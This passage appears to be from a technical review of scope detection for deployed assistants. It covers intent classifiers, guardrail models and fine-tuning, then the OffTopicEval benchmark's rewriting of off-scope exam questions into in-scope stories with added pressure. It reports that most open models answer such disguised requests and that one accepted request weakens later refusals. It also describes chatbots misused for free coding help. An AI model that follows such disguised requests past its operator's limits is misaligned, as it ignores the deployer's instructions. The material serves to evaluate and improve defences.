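Stoica and colleagues claim only empirical resistance for ROSS, but median smoothing can support a proof, and they cite earlier work that used it to certify object detectors. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a perturbation has Euclidean length $r$, the median score of the perturbed image can't exceed the quantile $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ of the noisy scores around the original, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A perturbation of length $\sigma$ can therefore raise the median at most to about the 84th percentile of those original scores,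 and one of length $2\sigma$ to about the 98th.

An attack at 8/255 is far longer. If it changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by the full amount, its Euclidean length is

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74,$$

or about 17 times the noise level of 0.1, assuming pixel values that run from 0 to 1. (If the noise is added after the usual rescaling of CIFAR images, it is smaller in pixel terms and the ratio is higher still.) The bound is then a score that only about one noisy copy in $10^{67}$ exceeds. In practice this is the highest score the detector can give, so the proof excludes nothing.

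Taking more copies wouldn't solve the problem. With the highest of 25 sampled scores as the cap, one could certify with 95% confidence only changes of about half a brightness step per pixel. A budget of 1/255 would need about 200 copies, and 2/255 would need more than 400,000. Raising the noise to match the attack isn't an option either, because clean AUROC had already dropped to 58.84% at a noise level of 0.25. Interval bounds do better because they limit each pixel separately, as the attacker's budget does.

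### Changes outside the budget

All these bounds and tests concern small changes to pixel values. Shifting a photograph one pixel sideways can change the brightness along an edge by far more than 8 steps, even though the picture still shows the same thing. Meinke and colleagues say their design could work with other kinds of limit but would need something other than interval bounds. Stoica and colleagues leave changes of meaning and real-world corruptions to future work.

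The bounds are even less useful against a change in a request's wording or setting. Interval bounds need a numerical range for each input value, and no set of ranges covers every way of making the same request while excluding other requests.

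## What topical classifiers learn from off-scope examples

Most scope detectors for text learn from example requests, so what they refuse depends on which off-scope examples their developers can find.

In 2019 Larson and colleagues compared three ways to build a scope detector, using their dataset of 150 supported kinds of request, now known as CLINC150. The first is the confidence threshold described earlier. The second adds "off-scope" to the classifier as a 151st class. The third puts a separate yes-or-no classifier in front of the main one. The table gives BERT's results in per cent.

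| Design | Off-scope training data | In-scope accuracy | Off-scope queries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on confidence | None | 96.2 | 52.3 |
| Extra class | 100 queries | 96.9 | 40.3 |
| Extra class | 250 queries | 96.7 | 59.2 |
| Separate classifier in front | 250 queries | 94.4 | 46.5 |
| Separate classifier in front | 250 queries and 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 96.0 | 40.4 |

The best detector in the study caught 66.0% of off-scope queries. These classifiers are tiny by current standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the classifiers' failure is still instructive. An extra class trained on 100 off-scope queries did worse than a threshold that needed no off-scope training data. Each supported kind of request also had 100 training queries, which is plenty for learning what "transfer money" looks like, but 100 queries can't represent everything the assistant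 doesn't do.

The Wikipedia sentences made BERT slightly worse, although some simpler classifiers gained from them. People don't talk to assistants in encyclopedia prose, so a classifier can probably tell these sentences from real queries by style without learning anything about scope. Style doesn't help with the real off-scope queries in CLINC150, and topic helps only a little. For example, "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is in scope and "create a contact labeled mom" is off-scope only because the assistant has a feature for sending texts but not for creating contacts.

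### Overlapping topics and misleading words

The same difficulty occurs in commercial use. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform on which more than 10,000 customers build assistants, usually without training in machine learning. They expect an assistant to recognise unsupported requests that are close to its subject. These are harder to catch than requests from a different domain because they share much of their meaning with supported ones.

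Confidence is also a poor guide when supported topics overlap. Suppose a customer asks to talk to an agent about a retirement account, and the assistant supports both "agent" and "retirement account". The classifier may split its probability almost equally between them. The highest probability is then low, so an assistant that uses a confidence threshold refuses a request that fits two supported topics.

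Single words can also mislead a detector. The designer of an assistant that sells phones might list "galaxy" as a synonym for "cell phone". One simple technique in the paper joins all such synonyms into an artificial in-scope example, so the detector treats each one as a sign of a supported request. Qian and colleagues say this works well in practice but ignores context. Their test case, a sentence defining a galaxy as a collection of gas, dust and stars, contains the synonym but has nothing to do with phones.

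To measure how well detectors generalise, the researchers took standard datasets and, where necessary, relabelled about a quarter of the supported material as off-scope. In a set of programming questions, for example, everything about Python became off-scope. A classifier with an extra off-scope class caught 92.76% of test queries of the kinds it had trained on, but only 32.69% of queries from other domains, which are usually easier to detect. The two averages cover different sets of datasets, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is very large. The classifier had learned to recognise Python questions, which is little help in detecting questions on unrelated subjects such as the weather.

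Qian and colleagues' remedy reduces the classifier's confidence when a query is far from every training example. If $d$ is the distance to the nearest example, the final confidence is

$$\text{conf}_{\text{final}} = \big(1 - f(d)\big)\,\text{conf},$$

where $f(d) = d$ for distances of 0.5 or more, and $f$ can be made to fall off faster below that, so that close matches lose little. A query at distance 0.7 with a confidence of 0.6 ends up at 0.18, just under the platform's default threshold of 0.2, and the assistant refuses it. If the nearest example is itself off-scope, the method adds a constant to the distance.

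This caught 71.43% of queries from other domains, more than twice as many as the extra class did. But it caught only 80.81% of the nearby kinds, and accuracy on in-scope queries fell by two to four points. On three small, unbalanced datasets chosen to resemble real deployments, it caught 54.94% of off-scope queries, compared with 38% to 44% for the alternatives.

### Artificial hard negatives

When real off-scope queries are scarce, developers can manufacture some. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, do this inside the network. BERT turns each query into a list of 768 numbers, its features. The method takes the features $h_\alpha$ and $h_\beta$ of two queries of different supported kinds and mixes them:

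$$h^{\text{off}} = \theta\, h_\beta + (1-\theta)\, h_\alpha, \qquad 0 < \theta < 1.$$

The classifier learns to put the mixture in the off-scope class, though the mixture need not correspond to any actual sentence. Because the mixture lies between two supported classes, the classifier has to draw a tight boundary around each. Zhan and colleagues also add easy negatives, which are sentences from unrelated sources such as film reviews.

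The tests of the method on CLINC150 treat only some of the 150 kinds of query as supported and the rest as off-scope. The measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of refused queries that really are off-scope) and recall (the share of off-scope queries that the detector refuses). The last row is the F1 of a detector that refuses every query, calculated from the sizes of the test sets.

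| Artificial off-scope examples | F1, 25% of kinds supported | F1, 75% of kinds supported |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences only | 36.91 | 48.29 |
| Mixed features only | 87.8 | 80.36 |
| Both | 92.35 | 86.28 |
| Refuse everything | 88.9 | about 58 |

Mixed features help far more than unrelated sentences. Similarly, *RODEO* found that for images, outliers close to the familiar data make better training material than distant ones. The last row matters for interpreting other papers' results, because when only a quarter of the kinds are supported, 80% of the test queries are off-scope, which makes a high F1 for refusals easy to get. The 75% setting is a better test, and the method has a real lead there.

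Too many mixtures can reduce accuracy. With 100 supported queries in each training batch, accuracy on a banking dataset held steady over a wide range of mixture counts but dropped noticeably at 5,000. Zhan and colleagues suspect that some mixtures land inside a supported kind. A customer's request to move money and see the new balance combines two supported kinds, and its features may well lie between them, where training examples are labeled "off-scope".

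*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) trains on the same two sorts of artificial example but uses two text encoders instead of one. The first is a general-purpose sentence encoder, and the second was trained to repair damaged sentences from the kind of text that assistants receive. Both stay fixed while a small classifier learns from their combined output. The final decision depends on a single threshold on the classifier's confidence. The table gives F1 in per cent when 75% of the kinds of request are supported.

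| Dataset | DROID, supported kinds | DROID, off-scope | Zhan and colleagues' method, off-scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 93.20 | 92.52 | 79.59 |
| BANKING77 (banking queries) | 89.11 | 91.21 | 59.89 |
| StackOverflow (programming questions) | 87.81 | 90.13 | 45.22 |

These results are strong for a detector with about 1.5 million trainable parameters and much better than anything available in 2019, but the comparison on banking and programming needs some caution. Rashwan and colleagues add CLINC150's 1,200 off-scope queries to every test set. These queries make up about 61% of the off-scope queries in the banking test, and a question about sports teams should be easy for a banking classifier to refuse. Zhan and colleagues' method scored 60.71% in its original banking test, which did not include these queries, and 59.89% in this comparison. The older methods may therefore have faced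 a harder test than DROID did. *DROID*'s results table also gives the softmax baseline identical figures for CLINC150 and StackOverflow, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake.

Much of DROID's advantage comes from its second encoder. On banking queries, when 25% of query types were supported, replacing this encoder with a version not adapted to assistant queries lowered F1 on the supported types from 90.82% to 65.61%. The adapted version was trained on text from CLINC150, which is also the source of the 1,200 added test queries. All the tests use single English queries, and none involves a user trying to evade the detector.

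### Checking the request against the operator's instructions

Each of these classifiers has one scope built in, so an operator who changes the policy has to train a new one. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, avoid this retraining by giving the detector two inputs, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the user's request. The detector estimates the probability that the request is irrelevant to the instructions. The same detector can then serve a healthcare assistant and a legal one, as long as each has a well-defined job, because no request is off-topic under a prompt like "chat about anything".

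Chua and colleagues wanted a detector that would be ready before an application had any users. They asked GPT-4o to write more than two million pairs of system prompts and requests, half of them on-topic, and trained two models on a small part of these. One, a cross-encoder, reads the system prompt and the request together as one text. The other, a bi-encoder, processes them separately and then compares the results. The table covers 17,201 held-out pairs.

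| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bi-encoder, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Similarity of the two texts, no training | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to refuse | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o Mini, asked to classify | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The agency has used the guardrail internally since September 2024. A check takes about 0.03 seconds on a modest graphics card, and operators typically set the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6.

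A score of 0.99 is less impressive when GPT-4o wrote both the training pairs and the test pairs. Its off-topic requests include unrelated ones, such as asking a healthcare assistant for a Python program, whereas those in CLINC150 are close to the supported topics. Chua and colleagues attribute the detector's success to signals such as "semantic overlap, stylistic cues", and both are plentiful in this kind of generated data. Performance remained high on pairs written by other language models, though recall on Llama 3.1's pairs fell to 0.94 for the cross-encoder and 0.90 for the bi-encoder.

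The tests provide very little evidence about disguised requests. Chua and colleagues designed the data with attempts to get around the scope in mind, but they report no separate result for those attempts. They also took harmful requests from three outside collections and paired each with a random system prompt. The bi-encoder caught 86% to 99% of these and the cross-encoder 74% to 83%, although the cross-encoder had done better on the synthetic data. Random pairing makes the task easier, because a dangerous request will rarely have anything to do with, say, summarising legal documents. Another outside collection, JailbreakBench, does contain adversarial prompts, but because the pairing was random, nobody had written them around the subject of the assistant they were sent to, which is where a person rewriting a request would start.

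### Training the language model to stay in scope

An operator can also make the language model do the refusing. Yunis and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, mostly on Mistral-7B, a small open model:

- **Prompting** tells the model to answer only requests related to the named tasks and to reply "I cannot answer that." to all others. The other methods keep this prompt.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model on in-scope requests with correct answers and off-scope requests with the fixed refusal.
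- **Preference training** (direct preference optimisation, or DPO) gives the model both replies to each request and trains it to favour the answer for in-scope requests and the refusal for off-scope ones.
- **A probe** leaves the model alone. It averages the activations in each layer over the whole request and passes them to a small network, which decides whether the model should answer.
- **Circuit breakers** change the model so that its activations on off-scope requests become unrelated to what they were before, while those on in-scope requests stay nearly the same. Training penalises any remaining positive cosine similarity between old and new activations on off-scope requests. The model then tends to break down and repeat itself.

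In one experiment, the scope covered six kinds of classification and generation task, including judging the sentiment of reviews, summarising and writing stories. The off-scope training examples were mathematical word problems and tasks that involved working out the result of a described function. Yunis and colleagues then tested the model on new examples of those two kinds and on two kinds absent from training, question answering and requests from a general collection called Alpaca, such as writing a recipe. The figures are percentages of requests refused.

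| Method | Off-scope, kinds seen in training | Off-scope, unseen kinds | In-scope (wrongly refused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 70 | 42 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning | 95 | 28 | 1 |
| Preference training | 100 | 54 | 1 |
| Circuit breakers | 100 | 79 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 100 | 54 | 7 |
| Probe | 100 | 91 | 19 |

The fine-tuned model refused fewer requests of kinds absent from its training data than the model given only the prompt. It probably learned to refuse anything that looks like a calculation and answer everything else, which fits the training examples perfectly. Qian and colleagues' extra class failed in the same way.

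Some of these failures may not be real, because a general collection like Alpaca probably contains a few requests to summarise something or write a story, which this model was right to answer. There were also only two unseen kinds, and the margins of error are wide. The probe's false refusal rate, for example, was 19%, plus or minus 21 points. When Yunis and colleagues swapped the two groups, so that mathematics and programming were in scope and the other six kinds off-scope, the fine-tuned model refused 52% of the same unseen kinds. The probe refused 93% of them and wrongly refused only 4% of in-scope requests.

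Prompting did much worse here than in Chua and colleagues' test, where GPT-4o caught 97% of off-topic requests. The two results don't conflict, because GPT-4o is a far stronger model and its test was easier. Newer models probably follow a scope instruction better than Mistral-7B does. It's less clear that a better model would fix the problem with fine-tuning, since that problem comes from the examples.

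#### Variety matters more than quantity

Yunis and colleagues added more kinds of off-scope task to the training data while keeping the total at 2,048 examples. Fine-tuning improved greatly as the variety grew, but circuit breakers were better when there was little variety. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked quite well with as few as 128.

Near misses alone are not enough either. In the appendices to the study, Yunis and colleagues tried to restrict a model to summarising news. When the only off-scope training examples were other summarising tasks, circuit breakers did very poorly on kinds of request not seen in training, though preference training did well. Circuit breakers still worked with similarly limited examples when the permitted task was sentiment analysis. A developer therefore needs off-scope examples both close to the boundary and far from it, and can't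 be sure in advance which method will generalise to kinds of request the examples leave out.

Fine-tuning also improved the quality of in-scope answers, from 0.25 to 0.46 on the study's rough scale, while circuit breakers left it at 0.25. Circuit breakers were hard to tune because small changes in the number of training steps caused large changes in the results. Yunis and colleagues count their outputs as refusals even though these are often strings of repeated tokens, which would be unsuitable for a bank's customers. For these reasons, they recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe if varied examples are available.

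#### When users bring something new

Suppose a bank's assistant receives 950 in-scope requests and 50 off-scope requests of a kind missing from its training. At the rates in the table, the fine-tuned model would wrongly refuse about 10 customers and answer 36 of the 50 off-scope requests. With the probe, the assistant would answer only about 5 of the 50 but refuse about 180 customers with legitimate questions. Few banks would accept that, and loosening the probe's threshold would let more off-scope requests through.

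Nobody disguised any of the requests in this experiment. A scope detector can fail without any attacker when people start asking for different things, for example when customers paste in their tax returns for the assistant to complete in tax season. The bank can at least collect those requests afterwards and train the detector on them.

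## Off-scope requests rewritten to look in-scope

People already get shop and support assistants to do unrelated work, often just by asking. In March 2026, someone posted a conversation in which Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, answered a technical question about turning a robot's sensor readings into digital data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* (2026), the formula was correct, and phrases such as "tactile sensors" may have made the question look like a product search. When the outlet tried Rufus, the assistant compared x86 and ARM processors on the first attempt, but later attempts mostly failed. A reader reasonably objected that a shop ought to be able to compare processors, and whether that request was out of scope depends on Amazon's policy for Rufus.

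Pepper, which takes orders for the restaurant chain Chipotle, is a clearer case. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that developers found Pepper could answer complex coding questions and write Python programs. One developer then worked out how to send it requests from other software, and another connected it to a coding tool as a free substitute for paid models. Chipotle changed the system soon afterwards. The article relies on the developers' accounts and includes no comment from the company. The second developer told Gizmodo that people want a lot of AI computing power and can't afford it, which would be a motive for evasion.

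The Conversation's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* reports that in January 2024 a customer of the British parcel firm DPD asked its chatbot to write a poem criticising the company and then to swear. The chatbot did both, and DPD disabled it.

None of these reports describes a carefully disguised request. But an operator who reads them will probably tighten the assistant's instructions, so a plain request for Python code will fail more often. A user who still wants the code will then have to make the request look like part of the assistant's job.

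### The same question in a different setting

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, call this kind of rewriting prompt laundering, and they define it by what stays the same. Let $c(x)$ be the query content of a request $x$, meaning the least information that a rewriting must keep for the request to get the same response. A transformation $T$ turns an off-scope request $x$ into a rewritten request $x'$ when

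$$x' = T(x) \quad \text{and} \quad c(x') = c(x).$$

Suppose $x$ is a four-option multiple-choice question about which organ produces insulin. A version rewritten for a bank's assistant may add any amount of banking material around the question, but the correct answer must still be the pancreas.

The definition assumes that content alone decides scope, so any rewriting that keeps the content of an off-scope request must also be off-scope. This clearly holds for the insulin question, but the same calculation, such as 4% of 2,500, can appear in a child's homework or in a genuine question about savings. OffTopicEval's subjects include elementary mathematics and accounting, so a few of its rewritten questions may now be in scope. This is unlikely for most of its other subjects, such as virology and prehistory.

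An evader can frame an off-scope request as in-scope by inventing a situation in which it comes up during the assistant's normal work, or by renaming parts of it in the vocabulary of that work. An evader can also add pressure, for example by claiming that a refusal would break some rule. Pressure discourages the assistant from refusing but doesn't make the request look in-scope. OffTopicEval's rewritings combine a framing with pressure, so its results give only limited evidence about the effect of either one alone.

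### Twenty-one assistants and 3,351 exam questions

*OffTopicEval* (ICLR 2026) uses the language model itself as the scope detector, with no separate classifier. Lei and colleagues give each model 21 sets of standing instructions, each for a different assistant job, such as banking support, hotel booking or medical scheduling. The instructed model has to identify off-scope requests and refuse them. An evader sees only an answer or a refusal. Because the model produces no detection score, the operator has no threshold to adjust and controls scope mainly through the wording of the instructions.

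Those instructions are quite thorough. The ones for BankHelper, the banking assistant, list what it may and may not do, provide a standard refusal for anything else, and include examples of good replies. They also tell it to discard off-topic requests bundled into banking questions, so the rewritten requests had to get past an explicit warning about a very similar tactic.

The off-scope questions come from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Lei and colleagues paired each question with a randomly chosen assistant and asked a small language model whether the question was relevant to that assistant's job. They kept irrelevant questions with fewer than 30 words, including the options, because short questions are easier to rewrite. This left 3,351 direct off-scope questions, which every assistant receives in the same form. Since the filter checked each question against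 only one assistant, a few may be in scope for another.

Llama-3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, then rewrote every question for every assistant, using a description of that assistant's job, which produced 70,371 requests in English. Lei and colleagues translated these into Chinese and Hindi, and took the direct questions in those languages from a multilingual edition of MMLU.

ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 in-scope questions per assistant, and only those that all three annotators judged in-scope stayed in the test. Like the off-scope questions, they are multiple-choice, so a model can't tell the two apart by format. But customers rarely send a bank multiple-choice questions, so the rate of false refusals in the benchmark may differ from the rate in real use.

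#### Did the rewritings keep the question?

Lei and colleagues used another language model, Mistral 24B, to extract and compare the core content of the original and rewritten versions. It classified the content as the same in 98.55% of cases. They also found that the correct answers to the two versions matched in about 98.97% of cases.

In a further test, five models answered the original exam questions and the versions rewritten for BankHelper. Accuracy fell by 12 to 14 percentage points after rewriting, for example from 83.5% to 71.3% for Llama-3.3 70B, and each model gave the same answer to both versions only 73% to 77% of the time. Lei and colleagues believe the extra material distracts the models, which is plausible because each question is now inside a long story. But the test can't rule out that the rewriting damaged more questions than the judge detected.

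Rewriting makes the answers less accurate, but it gets many more questions answered. Llama-3.3 70B answered about 30% of direct off-scope questions and 96% of rewritten ones. If the accuracy figures for the banking versions hold for all the assistants, an evader would get a correct answer about 25% of the time by asking directly and 68% by rewriting, a smaller gain than the acceptance rates alone suggest.

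### What the open models refused

Lei and colleagues tested open-weight models from six families. The table shows results for two models from each family on the English questions, in per cent. The last column is the benchmark's combined score.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Direct off-scope refused | Rewritten refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.32 | 80.42 | 35.82 | 73.33 |
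| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.48 | 56.67 | 35.17 | 62.63 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.57 | 81.89 | 23.95 | 65.10 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 | 23.84 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.71 | 94.22 | 18.21 | 63.78 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 93.33 | 39.37 | 10.78 | 39.53 |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.14 | 83.74 | 27.75 | 70.30 |
| Phi-4-mini 4B | 67.24 | 35.06 | 40.95 | 48.56 |
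| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Ministral 8B | 74.95 | 70.09 | 5.99 | 50.47 |

On average, these 12 models refused 69.7% of the direct questions and 25.8% of the rewritten ones. The paper's introduction gives a much lower failure rate of 12.24% on direct questions, but that figure matches only the average for Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B, the three models named beside it. The introduction also gives 70.72% as the failure rate after rewriting, but the paper's table shows that 70.72 is the increase in percentage points and that those three models failed on 82.96% of the rewritten questions.

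Testing a model only with plain off-scope questions can mislead an operator. Qwen-3 235B refused 99.32% of these questions and accepted 99.05% of in-scope ones, which looks almost perfect, but it answered 71.30% of the off-scope questions once they were rewritten to look in-scope. Mistral 24B refused nearly the same share of the plain off-scope questions and answered only 23.56% of the rewritten ones. But it also refused more than a quarter of in-scope questions, so some of its resistance comes from refusing a lot in general.

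A model that ignored scope would refuse rewritten requests and in-scope questions equally often, so comparing a model's two refusal rates is more informative than the 50% baseline, below which Lei and colleagues describe refusal rates as worse than random chance. Llama-3.3 70B kept a slight ability to tell the two apart, refusing 4.21% of rewritten requests and 0.38% of in-scope questions. Gemma-3 27B did worse than a model that ignores scope, refusing 18.21% of rewritten requests and 26.29% of in-scope questions. It was therefore more likely to answer an exam question rewritten to look like a banking question than a real banking question. The same was true of Ministral 8B, at 5.99% and 25.05%. These results resemble the reversed rankings that PGD produces in image detectors, although the in-scope questions didn't come with pressure not to refuse.

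Rewriting made each request longer, gave it an in-scope setting and told the assistant not to refuse. The fall from 69.7% to 25.8% reflects all three changes, so it shouldn't be credited to the disguise alone. Llama-3.3 70B also wrote the rewritings and was one of the models tested. It did worst of all the larger models, perhaps partly because the text suited it. That can't be the main explanation, since Ministral 8B, from another company, did almost as badly.

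#### How much the instructions matter

To see which instructions matter, Lei and colleagues divided them into eight parts and added one part at a time. With only the first part, Llama-3.3 70B refused 18.38% of direct off-scope questions and 0.17% of rewritten ones. With six parts, it refused 84.64% of direct questions but still only 5.00% of rewritten ones. Mistral 24B refused 88.90% of direct questions with only the first part, and its refusals of rewritten requests rose from 6.76% to 83.86% with six parts.

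The paper discusses this as an effect of length, but the gains are uneven. Adding the fifth part alone raised Mistral's refusals of rewritten requests from 31.27% to 72.49%. If the parts follow the order of the BankHelper instructions, the fifth contains the rules against manipulation, including the one about bundled requests, and the last two are the example replies and a summary. Those last two parts lowered the figure to 76.60%. Specific warnings seem to help some models more than extra text does.

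They also have a cost that the paper understates. It describes the effect on in-scope questions as marginal, yet Mistral accepted 90.57% of these with the shortest instructions and 71.73% with the full set. (Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after the user's message, which helped some models a great deal.)

#### Chinese and Hindi

The same 12 models refused rewritten requests more often in Chinese (33.5% on average) and Hindi (44.2%) than in English. Part of the increase comes from models that refused more requests of every kind. Phi-4-mini refused 98.36% of rewritten requests in Hindi, but it also refused more than half of the in-scope questions. Qwen-3 235B refused 61.57% of rewritten requests in Hindi while still accepting 97.62% of in-scope questions, so general over-refusal doesn't explain its result. Translation may have weakened some of the framings, which a model had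 written in English, so a person who wrote them in Hindi from the start might get fewer refusals.

### A score of 77.77 that hides the weakness

OffTopicEval summarises each model in one number, called operational safety. If $A$ is the share of in-scope questions accepted and $R$ is the average of the two refusal rates, the score is their harmonic mean:

$$OS = \frac{2AR}{A+R}, \qquad R = \frac{R_{direct} + R_{rewritten}}{2}.$$

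For Qwen-3 235B, $R$ is $(99.32 + 28.70)/2 = 64.01$, so the score is

$$\frac{2 \times 99.05 \times 64.01}{99.05 + 64.01} \approx 77.77.$$

The harmonic mean is low if either input is low, so it helps expose a model that refuses everything. But one of those inputs is the ordinary average of the two refusal rates, so a high rate on direct questions can offset a low rate on rewritten requests. A model that accepted every in-scope question, refused every direct off-scope question and answered every rewritten request would score 66.67. That is higher than eight of the 12 models in the table, although anyone could get off-scope answers from it by rewriting their questions.

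Detectors with similar combined scores can therefore behave very differently. Mistral 24B scored 79.96, about two points above Qwen-3 235B, but it refused more than twice as many rewritten requests and about 28 times as many in-scope questions. An operator who worries about annoying customers would choose Qwen, and one who worries about evasion would choose Mistral, but neither could tell which to choose from the combined score alone.

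The scores for the Gemma and Phi models in Chinese and Hindi also need recalculating, because they don't follow from the printed rates. The paper gives Gemma-3 12B a score of 13.90 in Chinese and presents this as a collapse. The formula gives about 38.9, which is still poor but not much worse than the model's score in English.

### Models that held up

Lei and colleagues also tested six closed models, available only through their makers' services, on the English questions.

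| Model | Direct off-scope refused | Rewritten refused | In-scope accepted | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.90 | 99.19 | 94.76 | 97.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 99.81 | 97.45 |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.62 | 92.68 | 64.76 | 77.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.90 | 77.96 | 99.90 | 60.05 |
| GPT-5 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 99.05 | 89.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98.86 | 37.32 | 96.67 | 79.90 |

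Rewriting had almost no effect on two of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.90% of direct questions and 99.19% of rewritten ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95% of both. Opus still accepted 99.81% of in-scope questions and Gemini 94.76%, so neither was simply refusing everything. The abstract's statement that all the models "remain highly operationally unsafe" covers only the open ones. These two results show that a general language model given only written instructions can recognise an off-scope question inside an in-scope story. Using a model as its own detector therefore doesn't inevitably lead to the large drop seen in the open models.

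Claude 3.5 Haiku answered more than nine out of ten direct off-scope questions but refused 77.96% of the rewritten ones, so asking directly worked far better. The most likely explanation is that Haiku treated the direct exam questions as harmless but the pressure in the rewritten ones as a sign of manipulation. If so, its refusals had little to do with scope, and a rewriting with less pressure might have worked. Lei and colleagues note that Haiku failed to refuse direct questions but don't test why it refused the rewritten ones more often.

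GPT-5 fell in between, refusing nearly every direct question but answering more than a third of the rewritten ones. The cheaper Gemini model answered almost two-thirds. This matters because companies that pay for every customer conversation have good reason to choose a cheaper model.

All six closed models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so an operator can't use the scores to predict how a current model will do. Two models from one company gave very different results, which suggests testing the exact model in use.

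A model with a high refusal rate on OffTopicEval could still be evaded by someone more determined, because the benchmark uses one rewriting per question and assistant and doesn't revise it when a model refuses. Lei and colleagues show examples in which a further transformation got ChatGPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer a coding question that the models' instructions ruled out. They withhold the method and give no success rate, so the examples prove only that such failures exist.

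### Reasoning helped two models and hurt the others

Some language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This might help with disguised requests by giving the model more chance to work out what the user is asking. Lei and colleagues compared seven Qwen-3 models with and without reasoning. The figures are percentages of English requests refused.

| Model | Direct, no reasoning | Direct, reasoning | Rewritten, no reasoning | Rewritten, reasoning |
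|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | 96.52 | 37.91 | 17.49 | 3.92 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 81.89 | 99.52 | 23.95 | 93.10 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 98.64 | 60.54 | 16.35 | 5.40 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 98.96 | 47.69 | 45.95 | 5.91 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 59.57 | 92.14 | 9.10 | 49.07 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 18.53 | 2.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 36.69 | 9.94 | 2.20 | 3.35 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more vulnerable, probably because their reasoning leads them to accept the request. With reasoning, five of the seven models did worse on direct questions, and the three largest of those five also did much worse on rewritten ones. But in the other two, reasoning raised refusals of rewritten requests, from 23.95% to 93.10% in the 30B model and from 9.10% to 49.07% in the 4B model. Across all seven, the average refusal rate for rewritten requests rose from 16.6% to 23.1%.

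In the paper's list of models, the 30B and 4B versions with and without reasoning are separate models, which Qwen trained and released under different names. The paper lists only one model for each of the other five sizes, so those comparisons switch reasoning on and off in the same network. The two large improvements may therefore come from different training as much as from reasoning itself. For an operator, the safest reading is that turning on reasoning in an existing assistant could make its scope detection much worse, and that a model trained specifically for reasoning might do much better.

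Model size doesn't reliably predict whether a model will refuse rewritten requests either. The two smallest Qwen models accepted nearly all of them, but among the versions without reasoning, the 8B model refused more than the 235B model did, though it also refused about 12% of in-scope questions.

### After one request gets through

Each test so far sent the assistant a single request in a new conversation. In a longer conversation, the model also reads the earlier requests and its own answers. Lei and colleagues tested how this history affects refusals in HRHelper, an assistant for human-resources questions. They first sent each model a rewritten request that it had previously accepted, then measured how often it refused the next off-scope request. The table compares this refusal rate with the rate at the start of a conversation, in per cent.

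| Model | Direct, at the start | Direct, after one success | Rewritten, at the start | Rewritten, after one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.60 | 52.99 | 68.92 | 2.79 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 97.66 | 99.06 | 74.16 | 23.28 |
| Phi-4 15B | 87.55 | 58.67 | 66.69 | 8.28 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 99.90 | 80.64 | 94.89 | 69.54 |
| Mistral 24B | 99.86 | 99.27 | 92.92 | 29.17 |

Once one rewritten request had succeeded, all five models refused far fewer of the later ones. Mistral 24B, the strongest open model in the main test, went from refusing 92.92% to 29.17%. Gemma and Mistral still refused almost all plain off-scope questions, but Llama-3.3 70B began to answer nearly half of them, so an evader could have stopped rewriting requests after one message and still got many answers.

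These figures describe one unusually strict assistant. At the start of a conversation, Llama-3.3 70B refused 68.92% of HRHelper's rewritten requests, compared with 4.21% across all 21 assistants. If both tests used the same questions, the other 20 assistants must have refused only about 1% on average. An earlier success could hardly lower that rate further, so the two-turn effect matters most for assistants that otherwise refuse many of these requests.

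An evader may not need a first success. In a test on BankHelper, Lei and colleagues put several ordinary banking questions before an off-scope one. As the number of banking questions grew, most models refused fewer off-scope questions asked directly, and rewritten requests succeeded more often, especially with Gemma. Qwen-3 hardly changed. These shifts were mostly smaller than those in the HRHelper test, although the two tests used different assistants and can't be compared exactly. Honest customers also ask several banking questions in a row, so an operator has little reason to suspect the earlier messages.

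Mistral refused about 5% of the opening requests in the two-turn test, although Lei and colleagues had chosen those requests because Mistral had accepted them before. The open models picked their words partly at random, so they could answer a request once and refuse it the next time. A refusal rate based on single attempts therefore overstates how well such an assistant would resist someone who resends a refused message.

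## Why rewriting defeats scope detectors more easily than random shifts

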